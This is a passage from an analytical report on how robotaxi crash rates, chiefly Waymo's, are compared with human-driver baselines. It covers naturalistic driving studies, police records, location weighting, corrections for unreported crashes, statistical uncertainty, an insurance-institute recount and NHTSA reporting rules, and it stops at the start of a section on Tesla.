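Carsten, Kircher and Jamson (2013), in *Vehicle-based studies of driving in the real world*, warn that recording people on real roads doesn't by itself make a study rigorous, partly because the participants are volunteers. Dingus and colleagues recruited theirs with flyers and classified ads, and deliberately included extra young and high-mileage drivers to capture more crashes, which makes the human baseline look worse. They also tried to avoid extremely safe and extremely unsafe drivers. They replaced a few participants, in some cases after repeated crashes in a leased car, and replacing crash-prone drivers makes the baseline look better.

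The sample was probably riskier than the public. It had 15 police-reported crashes in about 2 million miles, or 7.5 per million, compared with a national rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022. Individual drivers also had a large effect on the near-miss count. The driver with 56 near misses accounted for 7% of the study's total.

Participants may also drive more carefully because they know about the cameras. Dingus and colleagues found fewer events in the first hour and no clear trend over the following year, and concluded that drivers adapt very quickly. But the cameras were present all year, so if drivers stayed slightly more careful throughout, this comparison would not reveal it, and the baseline would make people look safer than they normally are.

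The cameras also miss some driving. The 100-Car computers took 90 seconds to start up, and SHRP 2 recordings usually begin about 30 seconds after the driver turns on the ignition. If a driver reverses into a post while leaving a parking space, there may be no usable record of it.

Another weakness is that the SHRP 2 recordings ended in 2013. Since then, automatic emergency braking has become common and phones have changed, so drivers today may be better or worse than the ones recorded. Teoh and colleagues note that naturalistic data are also tied to particular places and not always easy to obtain.

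Analysts also disagree about whether a clip shows a real event. In tests during the 100-Car Study, they agreed with expert reviewers about 88% of the time, with individual scores ranging from 65% to 100%. The clips included roughly 100,000 false alarms, so wrongly accepting 1% of them would add about 1,000 events to the count. Two managers coded all the crashes and near misses themselves, which probably made those counts more consistent but also more dependent on their judgement.

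### Making a near miss comparable

A robotaxi records far more than a volunteer's car does. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, writing for Waymo, say the human data will usually be the limiting factor and recommend converting the machine's records to match. For near misses, this would mean running the same triggers on the robotaxi's speed, acceleration and distance readings, and ignoring anything the volunteer's equipment would have missed. It would be harder to keep the analysts from knowing which clips came from the robotaxi. Video could reveal this, but animated reconstructions of events, which the 100-Car team also made, might not.

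These steps would make the share recorded more similar, but whether an event counts as a near miss would still depend on driving style. A machine that passes within inches of a cyclist it never detected may have no near miss, just like one that detects the cyclist early and slows gently, because nobody took evasive action. The 100-Car Study had a category for very close passes without a reaction, but it grouped them with the milder incidents. A fairer definition would use how close the vehicles came and how fast they were closing, whether or not anyone braked. Analysts would still have to check the clips, since measurements alone could not separate danger from ordinary driving.

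Comparing one type of conflict at a time would also help, because the number of near misses per crash varies so much between types. In *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, Goodall (2021) used naturalistic data to compare crashes, rather than near misses, of a single type, in which another vehicle hits the car from behind. This type made up 73% of automated vehicles' crashes in autonomous mode in California.

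To estimate crashes from near misses, researchers would also need to know how many near misses the machine has per crash, which they can measure only once it has had enough crashes. A large fleet like Waymo's could provide this ratio, but it has already driven far enough for researchers to compare many types of crash directly. A new company with a million miles needs the near-miss estimate more, but its cars haven't yet had enough crashes to measure the ratio.

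## Police records and Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo compares crashes rather than near misses, and it takes the human figures from police records, which cover every driver in a county. These records contain no mileage and leave out many crashes, so Waymo has to get mileage from another source and estimate how many crashes are missing.

### From police files to a rate per mile

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023) describe the basic method in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*. They took police-reported crashes in 2022 from Arizona and California state files, and estimates of miles driven from the two states' transport departments. They then kept only driving that resembled Waymo's, which meant passenger vehicles on surface streets, not freeways, in the counties that contain Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles.

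Analysts have to apply each filter to both the crashes and the miles driven. If they removed freeway crashes but kept freeway miles, human drivers would look much safer than they are. Filtering both the same way is difficult because mileage data are far less detailed than crash data. For example, the states' mileage tables don't separate cars from heavy trucks, so Scanlon and colleagues estimated the passenger vehicles' share from federal figures for urban areas in each state.

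In San Francisco County, the filters had a large effect:

| San Francisco County, 2022 | Crashed vehicles | Million miles | Crashed vehicles per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vehicles, all roads | 9,482 | 2,239 | 4.2 |
| Passenger vehicles, all roads | 8,492 | 1,932 | 4.4 |
| Passenger vehicles, surface streets | 5,049 | 862 | 5.9 |
| The same, injury crashes only | 3,426 | 862 | 4.0 |

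Freeways accounted for 55% of the passenger miles but only 41% of the crashed vehicles. Leaving freeway data in would make people look safer than they are on the streets Waymo uses. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, extends the method to freeways, but Waymo's published comparison still covers only surface streets.

### Weighting by where the cars drive

A county average can still mislead, because robotaxis don't spread their miles around a county the way its residents do. Suppose people do 20% of their driving downtown and the rest in the suburbs, and have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. The county average is then 2.8.

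Suppose a robotaxi fleet does 80% of its driving downtown and has 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, which is only 7% below the county average for human drivers. If human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 elsewhere, they would have 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2 if they drove where the fleet drives, which is twice the fleet's rate.

The error can also favour the fleet. If the fleet does 90% of its driving in the suburbs, people driving on the same streets would have 2.4 crashes per million miles. A fleet with the same crash rate would look 14% safer than the county average.

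Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, turned this into the method that Waymo now uses. They divided each county into cells of about 1.3 square kilometres, calculated the human crash rate in each, and averaged those rates in proportion to Waymo's miles:

**weighted baseline = sum of (Waymo's miles in a cell × human crash rate in that cell) ÷ Waymo's total miles**

By June 2024, the weighting had raised the human baseline for injury crashes by 38% in San Francisco, 34% in Los Angeles and 19% in Phoenix. Without it, human drivers would have looked safer than they were on Waymo's routes.

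The size of the adjustment depends on when the analyst makes it. Waymo drove most of its first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco in the Sunset, a neighbourhood where people crash less than in the rest of the city. The weighting therefore lowered the baseline, and a citywide average would have overstated Waymo's safety relative to human drivers. Waymo then expanded towards the north-east of the city, where crash rates are higher, and the weighted baseline rose well above the average. Chen and colleagues found a similar difference in Arizona. For an early fleet that drove only in the suburb of Chandler, the weighting changed the police-reported crash rate by 1%, compared with 14% for the later fleet that also served central Phoenix.

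The baseline seems to have changed again since then. Raising San Francisco's injury rate, corrected for unreported crashes, by 38% would give about 8.0 per million miles, but Waymo's latest baseline for the city is 6.71. The latest baselines for Phoenix and Los Angeles are also lower than the 2024 weights would imply. The most likely reason is that the service has spread into quieter areas, although Waymo also revises its methods from time to time.

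The weighting can't capture differences within a cell, such as those between a busy six-lane road and a dead-end street a few hundred metres away. The federal mileage data also leave out many local roads. Chen and colleagues expect large cells to hide part of the difference between Waymo's driving and everyone else's. If so, the adjustment is usually too small, which favours the human drivers in districts with high crash rates.

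### Adding the crashes that police never record

Waymo also divides the police count of injury crashes by the estimated share of these crashes that police record. It uses federal figures from *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023), which estimates that 31.9% of injury crashes and 59.7% of crashes that only damage property go unreported.

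Waymo's page cites the federal report for two different estimates of the share of property-damage-only crashes that go unreported, 60% in one place and 69.7% in another. The report's table lists 6.5 million unreported crashes out of 10.9 million, or 59.7%, so 69.7% looks like a typing error. The discrepancy doesn't affect Waymo's main results, which leave out crashes with only property damage.

The injury figure began with the 15.4% from the M. Davis telephone survey. An earlier edition of the federal report combined the survey with police records and two national sources of injury data to get a higher estimate. Blincoe and colleagues raised it again for the 2023 edition because the earlier estimate had covered injuries to the person on the phone but not to others in the same vehicle. Counting everyone in the vehicle increased the number of injured people by a factor of 1.51, and the researchers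 scaled up the unreported injuries to match. Without that step, the unreported share would be about 24%.

The federal table gives the same 31.9% for injured people, vehicles and crashes, which implies that unreported crashes injure as many people, on average, as reported ones. Unreported crashes are milder and probably injure fewer people each. If so, the unreported injuries are spread over more crashes than the table implies, and Waymo's correction is too small.

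The property damage figure depends more on insurance data, because insurers had more claims than the survey or the police data could account for. Police also don't write a report every time a driver calls them. For them to write one, the damage has to reach $300 in Arizona or $1,000 in California, and in Pennsylvania a vehicle has to be towed.

Serious injuries are much less likely to go unreported than minor ones. Blincoe and colleagues estimate that police records miss 34% of people with minor injuries, 27% of those with moderate injuries and 6% of those with serious ones. They assume that the records include everyone with a worse injury.

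Waymo applies the correction, which it rounds to 32%, only to the category of crashes with any injury. It makes no correction for crashes with a serious injury or death. It also makes none for crashes in which an airbag goes off, because nobody has estimated how many of those go unreported. Leaving these categories uncorrected probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

The effect could be large in San Francisco. Scanlon and colleagues cite a project in which the city's health department compared hospital records with police reports and found no police report for 39% of severely injured vehicle occupants, 33% of cyclists and 28% of pedestrians. The department counted any visit to a trauma centre as severe, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the federal 6%. Still, they suggest that the baseline for serious injuries in San Francisco is too low.

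For the mildest crashes, the estimates vary too much to be useful. With the federal correction, human drivers in San Francisco have 10.5 crashes of any kind per million miles. Scanlon and colleagues get 17.6 with a correction from the SHRP 2 drivers, whom researchers filmed. A study of recorded ride-hailing drivers in the city found 64.9. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) compared Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles with baselines of this kind. Three comparisons showed a statistically significant reduction and three did not.

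### Results through June 2026

Waymo publishes crash rates and the number of crashes avoided, from which the approximate crash counts follow:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human baseline, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected of human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% |
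| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% |

The overall baseline of 3.77 is an average of five city baselines, weighted by Waymo's miles in each. San Francisco contributes 30% of the miles but 54% of the expected injury crashes, because its baseline is high. Leaving San Francisco out lowers Waymo's reduction in injury crashes to about 73%. An error in San Francisco's police data or mileage would therefore affect the result much more than a similar error in Phoenix, even though Waymo has driven more miles in Phoenix.

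The size of the reduction also depends heavily on the type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the human baseline. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with an expected 169. These include crashes where someone drives into the back of the robotaxi, and they make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. This pattern is consistent with *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, which found that intersection and single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes.

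### How wrong would the baseline have to be?

The correction for unreported crashes is the least certain part of the injury baseline, and it is easy to remove. Multiplying 3.77 by 0.68 gives about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, which reduces Waymo's advantage from 82% to 74%. Harsher changes reduce it further:

| Human baseline for injury crashes | Per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
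| As published | 3.77 | 82% |
| Assuming 24% go unreported, not 32% | 3.37 | 80% |
| No correction for unreported crashes | 2.56 | 74% |
| No correction, and San Francisco left out | 1.69 | 60% |
| National rate on surface streets, no correction | 1.21 | 45% |

Waymo has 45% fewer injury crashes even in the last row, which is deliberately unfair to it. That row compares Waymo's cars, which drive mostly in large cities, with passenger vehicles on surface streets nationwide, and it assumes that police record every injury crash.

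For the gap to disappear, the true human rate would have to be 0.67, which would make the published baseline 5.6 times too high. Removing the correction for unreported crashes would lower the baseline by a factor of only about 1.5. The location weighting raised the injury baseline by at most 38% in any of the three cities that Chen and colleagues studied. Removing both would lower the baseline by a factor of about 2.

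The gap would also disappear if Waymo's own count missed more than four out of five of its injury crashes. The count may miss some, because it uses the initial reports that Waymo files, and people sometimes notice an injury a day or two later. But the reporting rule covers any *alleged* injury, and the cars' sensors record the collisions, so Waymo seems unlikely to have missed hundreds.

The test is less informative about serious injuries, because the Waymo figure depends on only three crashes. Waymo counts a serious injury only if the police report confirms it, and marks the crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If three more crashes turned out to qualify, the reduction would fall from 95% to 90%.

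### What a small number of crashes can show

Crash counts vary by chance even if the driving stays the same. A fleet that averages three serious crashes per 270 million miles might have one over the next 270 million, or six. If crashes happen independently and at a steady average rate, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of each count:

**probability of k crashes = e^(−μ) × μ^k ÷ k!**

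Here μ is the average number of crashes the fleet would have if it drove the same distance many times. Its true value is unknown, but three observed crashes give a 95% interval from 0.6 to 8.8. If μ were 8.8, the fleet would have a 2.5% chance of three crashes or fewer, and if μ were 0.6, it would have a 2.5% chance of three or more.

Human drivers would have had about 58 serious-injury crashes over the same distance, far outside that interval. This puts Waymo's reduction in such crashes between 85% and 99%. For its 183 injury crashes, the interval is 157 to 212, which gives a much narrower range for the reduction, from 79% to 85%.

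These intervals account only for chance variation in Waymo's crash count. They are calculated as if the human baseline were exact, and Waymo acknowledges that it has no straightforward way to put an interval around the 32% correction. For injuries, the choice of correction changes the result from 82% to 74%, and 74% is outside the interval. More driverless miles will narrow the interval without making the baseline more accurate.

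Small counts can mislead, especially when they are zero. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in both Atlanta and Los Angeles, but only the Los Angeles figure is strong evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo has driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, and human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would therefore have a 15% chance of having none. In Los Angeles, where human drivers would have had about 10, that chance is less than 1 in 10,000.

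Scanlon and colleagues calculated how far a fleet has to drive for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The answer depends on how rare the outcome is and how much safer the fleet is:

| Outcome | Fleet has 10% of the human rate | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.5 million miles | 5.7 million | 14.8 million |
| Serious injury or death | 56 million | 93 million | 240 million |
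| Death | 340 million | 560 million | 1,451 million |

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are enough for every case in the first two rows and for none in the third. But the table uses national crash rates, and a fleet in cities with higher rates would need fewer miles.

Deaths were the original concern. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. At the US death rate of the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles, a fleet would have a 5% chance of covering that distance without a death, because e^(−1.09 × 2.75) = 0.05. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have needed more than 12 years to drive that far, so Kalra and Paddock argued that test driving alone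 couldn't establish safety before the cars went on sale.

Waymo has now driven almost exactly the required 275 million miles, but with paying passengers rather than as a test before launch. That figure also applies only if the fleet has had no deaths. With one death, the same calculation gives about 435 million miles.

Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries instead of reporting them separately, because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. Whether the mileage is too small may depend on the human baseline. Over the same distance, human drivers would have been in about five fatal crashes at the national rate for surface streets, or about eight at the rates for Waymo's three oldest markets. If Waymo had been in two, the confidence interval would run from 0.2 to 7.2, which rules out eight but not five.

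### Objections and Waymo's replies

Waymo concedes that a national estimate of unreported crashes may not fit its cities, such as San Francisco and Phoenix. The survey behind the estimate is more than 15 years old, and police practice varies. In a request for information, NHTSA notes that some jurisdictions have stopped collecting reports of property-damage crashes and that others no longer send officers to them.

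For injury crashes, though, the unreported share can't be less than zero, so the worst case for Waymo under this objection is the 74% reduction without any correction. San Francisco's hospital records suggest that the unreported share there may even be higher than the national one. Scanlon and colleagues recommend giving results both with and without the correction, as Kusano and colleagues did for the first 7.1 million miles. In that study, the combined injury baseline was 2.80 with the correction and 1.92 without it, compared with 0.41 for Waymo. The headline on Waymo's page would be more informative if it included both results.

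The baseline also ignores the time of day. Waymo says the public mileage data are annual averages, which don't show when people drive. Chen and colleagues found a 2016 traffic study that does show this, but only for San Francisco. Waymo drove 40% of its miles there between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24% for all traffic, and those hours had more injury crashes per mile than average. Adjusting for this would raise the human baseline by 5% for injury crashes, 12% for serious injuries and 16% for airbag deployments, and lower it by 2% for deaths, with wide uncertainty.

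In San Francisco, ignoring the time of day makes people look slightly safer than they are. But it would be wrong to add the 5% to the location weighting without further checks. Some districts are probably both more dangerous and busier with robotaxis at night, so the two adjustments may partly count the same risk twice. Drunk drivers may also cause part of the extra risk at night, and whether a machine should get credit for being safer than they are is a separate question.

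Weather probably biases the comparison slightly in the other direction. Waymo's cars stop operating in heavy fog, heavy rain and blowing sand, while the human baseline includes crashes in those conditions. Chen and colleagues say such weather is fairly rare in the cities they studied and no mileage data exist to adjust for it.

Another possible bias in Waymo's favour is that its cars sometimes drive empty, such as on the way to a passenger, while a human-driven car always has at least one person inside who could get hurt. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries to people outside its cars, and that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes with an airbag deployment fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes, so empty cars can't explain much of the result.

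Waymo builds the baseline that people judge it against, and calculations can't settle that objection. Scanlon, Chen, Kusano and their colleagues wrote their papers as Waymo employees. They chose the filters, the correction and the outcomes to compare, and even an honest researcher can drift towards choices that help an employer.

The size of Waymo's advantage depends on which outcome is compared. Over the first 7.1 million miles, Kusano and colleagues found 85% fewer injury crashes than the human baseline but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes. Waymo's page leads with injuries and airbag deployments, and leaves the comparisons for minor crashes to its downloadable files. This is reasonable, because serious crashes matter more and their records are more complete. But people who read only the headline won't learn that the advantage was smaller for milder crashes.

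Waymo answers that its methods have passed peer review, most recently in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), and that it published its baselines before it had driven enough miles to use all of them. Publishing a baseline early makes it harder to pick a convenient one after seeing the results. Peer reviewers can judge the method, but they don't usually recount the crashes. Waymo therefore also releases a list of the crashes it counted, its mileage, and the human crash data for each map cell, so that others can repeat the calculation.

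Waymo's mileage is harder to check. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety points out in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, so outside researchers depend on Waymo's figure. But Waymo would have to have driven less than 50 million miles, rather than 271 million, for its 183 injury crashes to match the human baseline.

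## Independent recounts of robotaxi crashes

Waymo tries to make its comparison fair by adding an estimate of the human crashes that police never recorded. Outside researchers have instead tried leaving the police count alone and removing the robotaxi crashes that a person would not have reported. This avoids guessing how many human crashes are missing, but it requires deciding which robotaxi crashes to remove.

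### What companies have to report

The robotaxi crashes come from reports that companies file under the Standing General Order. NHTSA wrote the order to find safety defects, so it originally asked for far more than police would want to know. NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) defined a crash as any physical impact that caused, or allegedly caused, any injury, death or property damage. A company had to report one if the automated system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. A version that took effect on June 16, 2025, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), narrowed the rule:

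| | Before June 16, 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with only minor damage | All | Damage likely to exceed $1,000, or any damage if the automated car was the only vehicle or hit something |
| Deadline after a death or hospital treatment | One day | Five days |
| Deadline after a tow or airbag deployment | Five days | Five days |
| Crash involving several companies | Each must report | One report is usually enough |

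A company no longer has to report a crash in which another car rolls into its stopped robotaxi and does $600 of damage, but it must still report the crash if the robotaxi rolls into the other car. Newer files will therefore contain a larger share of crashes in which the robotaxi hit the other car, even if its driving hasn't changed.

The amendment also seems to leave out some minor injuries. If a car bumps a robotaxi from behind, causing less than $1,000 of damage and giving a passenger a sore neck but no hospital visit, the old order covered the crash but the new one doesn't appear to. Waymo nevertheless says that companies must report every crash with an alleged injury. It may report these crashes anyway, and an impact that hurts someone will often do more than $1,000 of damage to a car covered in sensors. Still, any unreported crashes would make robotaxis look safer, and front-to-rear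 crashes are nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

The new damage threshold is similar to the $1,000 at which drivers in California and Texas must report a crash, but it doesn't correct for underreporting. IIHS points out that drivers often don't report crashes because they want to protect their insurance premiums. A company that hides a crash, however, risks a fine of up to $27,874 a day.

### How the insurance institute recounted the crashes

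Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety used reports from July 2021 to December 2024, when the broader rule still applied. They started with 1,692 records, many of which were updates or duplicates, such as crashes that both General Motors and its robotaxi company Cruise had reported. Merging these left 977 incidents.

The researchers then removed 239 incidents that happened off public roads or while a person was driving, or that weren't crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. They kept crashes in which a test driver had grabbed the wheel at the last moment. They also removed two incidents whose accounts were too incomplete to judge, which left 736.

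For each of these crashes, the three authors read the company's written account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They didn't use the repair bill, because a light knock can destroy a sensor that an ordinary car doesn't have. A deployed airbag always counted as reportable. A complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene usually didn't.

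If two of the three coders agreed, their answer stood, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes, "maybe" for 79 and "no" for 577. To be cautious, they kept the "maybe" crashes, so 159 of the 736, or 22%, went into the analysis.

Unlike the legal threshold that Teoh and Kidd applied to Google's cars in 2017, this test is also meant to account for crashes that drivers should report but don't. Drivers fail to report about a third of injury crashes. If the coders imagined a driver who reports crashes more often than real drivers do, they kept too many robotaxi crashes in the count, which biases the comparison in favour of human drivers.

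As a check, Teoh and colleagues looked for signs of police involvement in the companies' reports and found them in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of the "no" crashes. They conclude that the coding was consistent and probably kept more crashes than police heard about. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the second is doubtful. About 92 of the 577 "no" crashes showed signs of police involvement, which brings the total for all three groups to about 180, more than the 159 crashes that the coders kept. Some of these may be minor crashes that police attended only because a robotaxi was involved, but the figures don't show that the coders kept more crashes than police heard about.

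### Results

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the 159 crashes. The study calculates rates only for Waymo, because no other company publishes enough mileage.

| | Waymo crashes | Waymo's driverless miles (millions) | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
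| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The 95% interval for the overall reduction is 60% to 75%. The Austin result means little because one fewer crash would have halved Waymo's rate there.

The overall human rate of 4.06 reflects where people drive, which could have distorted the overall comparison because Waymo drove about a third of its miles in San Francisco, where the study's human rate is lowest. Weighting the four human rates by Waymo's miles gives 3.84, which changes the reduction only from 68% to 67%.

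Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did human-driven cars, but the uncertainty interval for that result just includes no difference. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than that of human drivers, but this figure comes from only three crashes, and companies had to report even the slightest contact with a cyclist.

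### How much depends on the coders

The coders judged 64 of the 372 eligible reports about driverless Waymo cars to be reportable. A different judgement would change the result a great deal:

| Waymo crashes counted | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 25 ("yes" only) | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| 64 (as published) | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| 128 (twice as many) | 2.56 | 37% lower |
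| 203 | 4.06 | the same |
| 372 (every eligible report) | 7.45 | 83% higher |

The coders would have had to accept 55% of the reports instead of 17% to erase the difference, and an error that large seems unlikely. *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, by Doyeon Jang, used an AI model to apply a written version of the reasonable-person test to a similar set of crashes. The model labelled 26.8% of them "yes" or "maybe", compared with the institute's 21.6%. Raising Waymo's 64 crashes in the same proportion gives about 79, and a reduction of 61%. Counting crashes that involved police instead gives about 83, and a reduction of 59%, if police involvement was as common among Waymo's driverless crashes as in the whole sample.

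The San Francisco result is much less certain. Human drivers would have had about 38 crashes over the distance Waymo drove there, and the coders counted 25 for Waymo. If they had counted twice as many, Waymo's crash rate would have been 30% higher than that of human drivers. Even if 25 is the right count, chance variation gives an interval of about 4% to 58% for the reduction.

The recount is also only partly independent. The institute belongs to neither side, but it relied on Waymo's mileage data and on crash accounts that Waymo wrote, parts of which the company can keep confidential. The coders knew that every account described an automated car. They also never applied their test to crashes involving only human drivers, so nobody knows how well their judgment of what a reasonable person would report predicts what drivers do report. Researchers could check this by giving the same coders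 descriptions of such crashes, some reported and some not, and counting how often they correctly guess which were reported.

### Why the San Francisco figures disagree

Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, while the institute found 35% fewer crashes. Part of the gap arises because the institute's figure covers all reportable crashes, most of which hurt nobody. For injury crashes alone, the institute found 0.31 per million miles for Waymo and 1.27 for human drivers, a reduction of 76%, although Waymo had only five such crashes.

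The human baselines are much further apart than the percentages suggest. Waymo's earlier calculations for the city show where the difference arises:

| Human injury baseline for San Francisco | Crashed vehicles per million miles |
|---|---|
| The institute's, for the whole urban area in 2022 | 1.39 |
| Waymo's, for San Francisco County in 2022 | 4.0 |
| The same, corrected for unreported crashes | 5.8 |
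| Waymo's latest, with location weighting | 6.71 |

The area covered makes the biggest difference. The institute used the whole urban area, including Oakland, but Waymo drove mainly in San Francisco itself. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and defend the wider area as a reasonable comparison that is easy to define. However, it is a poor match and makes human drivers look safer than those on Waymo's streets.

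The mileage data may bias the result in the same direction. Official human mileage in the San Francisco area jumped 29% in 2024, which lowered the human crash rate from 2.72 to 2.03 per million miles. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in reporting, but say it didn't materially affect their overall conclusions. If the human rate had stayed at 2.72, the city's reduction would have been 43% instead of 35%.

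Waymo's comparison also gives a higher injury rate for its own cars in the city, at 0.67 compared with 0.31 in the institute's. Waymo counts every alleged injury, including minor ones that the institute's coders might reject. Its data run to June 2026, by which time the service had grown and its cars had driven five times as far in the area.

Across all cities, the two methods give almost the same reduction in injury crashes, 81% for the institute and 82% for Waymo. Waymo's method gives crash rates more than twice as high for both robotaxis and human drivers, so the ratio between them hardly changes. This agreement makes it less likely that either the 32% correction or the coders' judgement produced the result. But both studies use Waymo's mileage and crash reports, so the agreement doesn't rule out errors in that data.

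### Crashes and crashed vehicles

In 2024, Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and former adviser to NHTSA, published an analysis concluding that robotaxis crashed more often than human drivers. Critics objected that it compared different units, crashes per mile for people and crashed vehicles per mile for robotaxis.

The objection about units is sound, because a crash-level rate counts a crash between two human drivers only once. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the national rate of 1.9 crashes per million miles, rather than 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, makes the fleet look about 1.7 times as dangerous as it should.

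But the wrong unit can't explain a very large gap, which is a point in favour of taking Cummings's finding seriously. The institute's data on Waymo show how much each choice matters:

| Waymo crashes counted | Human baseline, per million miles | Waymo's rate relative to people |
|---|---|---|
| All 372 eligible reports | 1.9 crashes, national | 3.9 times |
| All 372 eligible reports | 3.3 crashed vehicles, national | 2.3 times |
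| All 372 eligible reports | 4.06 crashed vehicles, same cities | 1.8 times |
| 64 reportable crashes | 4.06 crashed vehicles, same cities | 0.3 times |

Waymo still looks worse than human drivers even after the unit and the location are corrected. Only removing the minor crashes reverses the result, and that step depends on someone's judgement of which crashes people would report. Readers can reasonably ask for proof that this judgement is right, but keeping the minor crashes is also a judgement, and a much less plausible one, because it assumes that drivers report every scratch to the police.

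Counting crashed vehicles also works better as fleets grow. If two robotaxis hit each other, as two of Cruise's did in April 2023 and again in May, counting incidents gives one crash even though two vehicles crashed. Counting injured people per mile has a similar flaw. Waymo notes that this rate will look lower the more often robotaxis collide with each other, because each injury is spread over the miles of two robotaxis instead of one.

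### Comparing the types of crash

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares only the mix of crash types, so it doesn't need mileage data. Jang compared 828 automated-car crashes from 2021 to 2024, up to 576 of which involved driverless cars, with a national sample of police-recorded crashes of human-driven cars.

The paper uses two definitions of a reportable crash. The first requires a tow, an airbag deployment or an injury more serious than a complaint of pain. The second is the written reasonable-person test. The paper claims a difference only if it appears under both definitions.

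Two differences passed. The share of driverless crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, was 23% to 46% of the share among human crashes. For single-vehicle crashes, the range was 19% to 56%. In the institute's recount, single-vehicle crashes were 6% of Waymo's reportable crashes and 13% of the human ones, a ratio of 0.47, which is within that range.

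Shares can be misleading on their own. If a fleet has half as many single-vehicle crashes per mile as human drivers but a tenth as many of every other type, single-vehicle crashes will make up a larger share of its total, even though it has fewer of them. A small share can likewise hide a high rate if the fleet has many crashes of other types. The institute's rates rule this out for Waymo, whose single-vehicle crashes fell by 85% per mile, but it remains possible for companies that don't publish their mileage.

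Companies often tow a robotaxi simply because it can't continue on its own, so counting every crash with a tow as serious made reversing crashes falsely appear ten times as common among driverless cars as among human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes were left in the robotaxi sample.

The result for turns is less certain than the result for single-vehicle crashes because it relies on an AI model's reading of the companies' accounts, and no separate record shows how often the model correctly identified these turns. Jang therefore calculated an upper limit on turning crashes by counting every left turn or U-turn among the vehicle movements that companies enter on the form. Turning crashes still made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers in the main comparisons, but not after Jang weighted the human sample to resemble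 the conditions in which the automated cars crashed.

The companies' wording also affected the AI model's answers. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model recognised only 7 of them from the text. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points to study rear-end crashes, and found that driverless cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck. For human drivers the ratio is one to one, since every rear-end crash between two cars involves one striking car and one struck car. Robotaxis that brake abruptly, causing more cars to hit them from behind, would also lower the ratio, so it doesn't measure good driving alone.

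When accounts were edited in ways that should have made no difference, Jang's model changed its answer on whether a crash was reportable in about 18% of tests. Changing the company's name altered 14% of the answers. The institute's coders read the same kind of company-written accounts, and nobody has tested whether the wording swayed them too. Hiding the company's name from coders, human or machine, would be an easy precaution.

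## Tesla's safety figures and the problem of unlike driving

Nobody sits in the driver's seat of a Waymo robotaxi, so every mile it drives counts as the machine's. Tesla's best-known safety figures come from privately owned cars that steer themselves while the owner watches. The owner decides when to switch the system on and can take over at any moment, so the miles driven with it on may be easier or harder than the miles driven with it off.

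Tesla has two driver-assistance systems. Autopilot steers and controls speed, and for years Tesla recommended it only for freeways. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also handles city streets, turns and traffic lights. Both require the driver to keep watching the road.

### What Tesla counts

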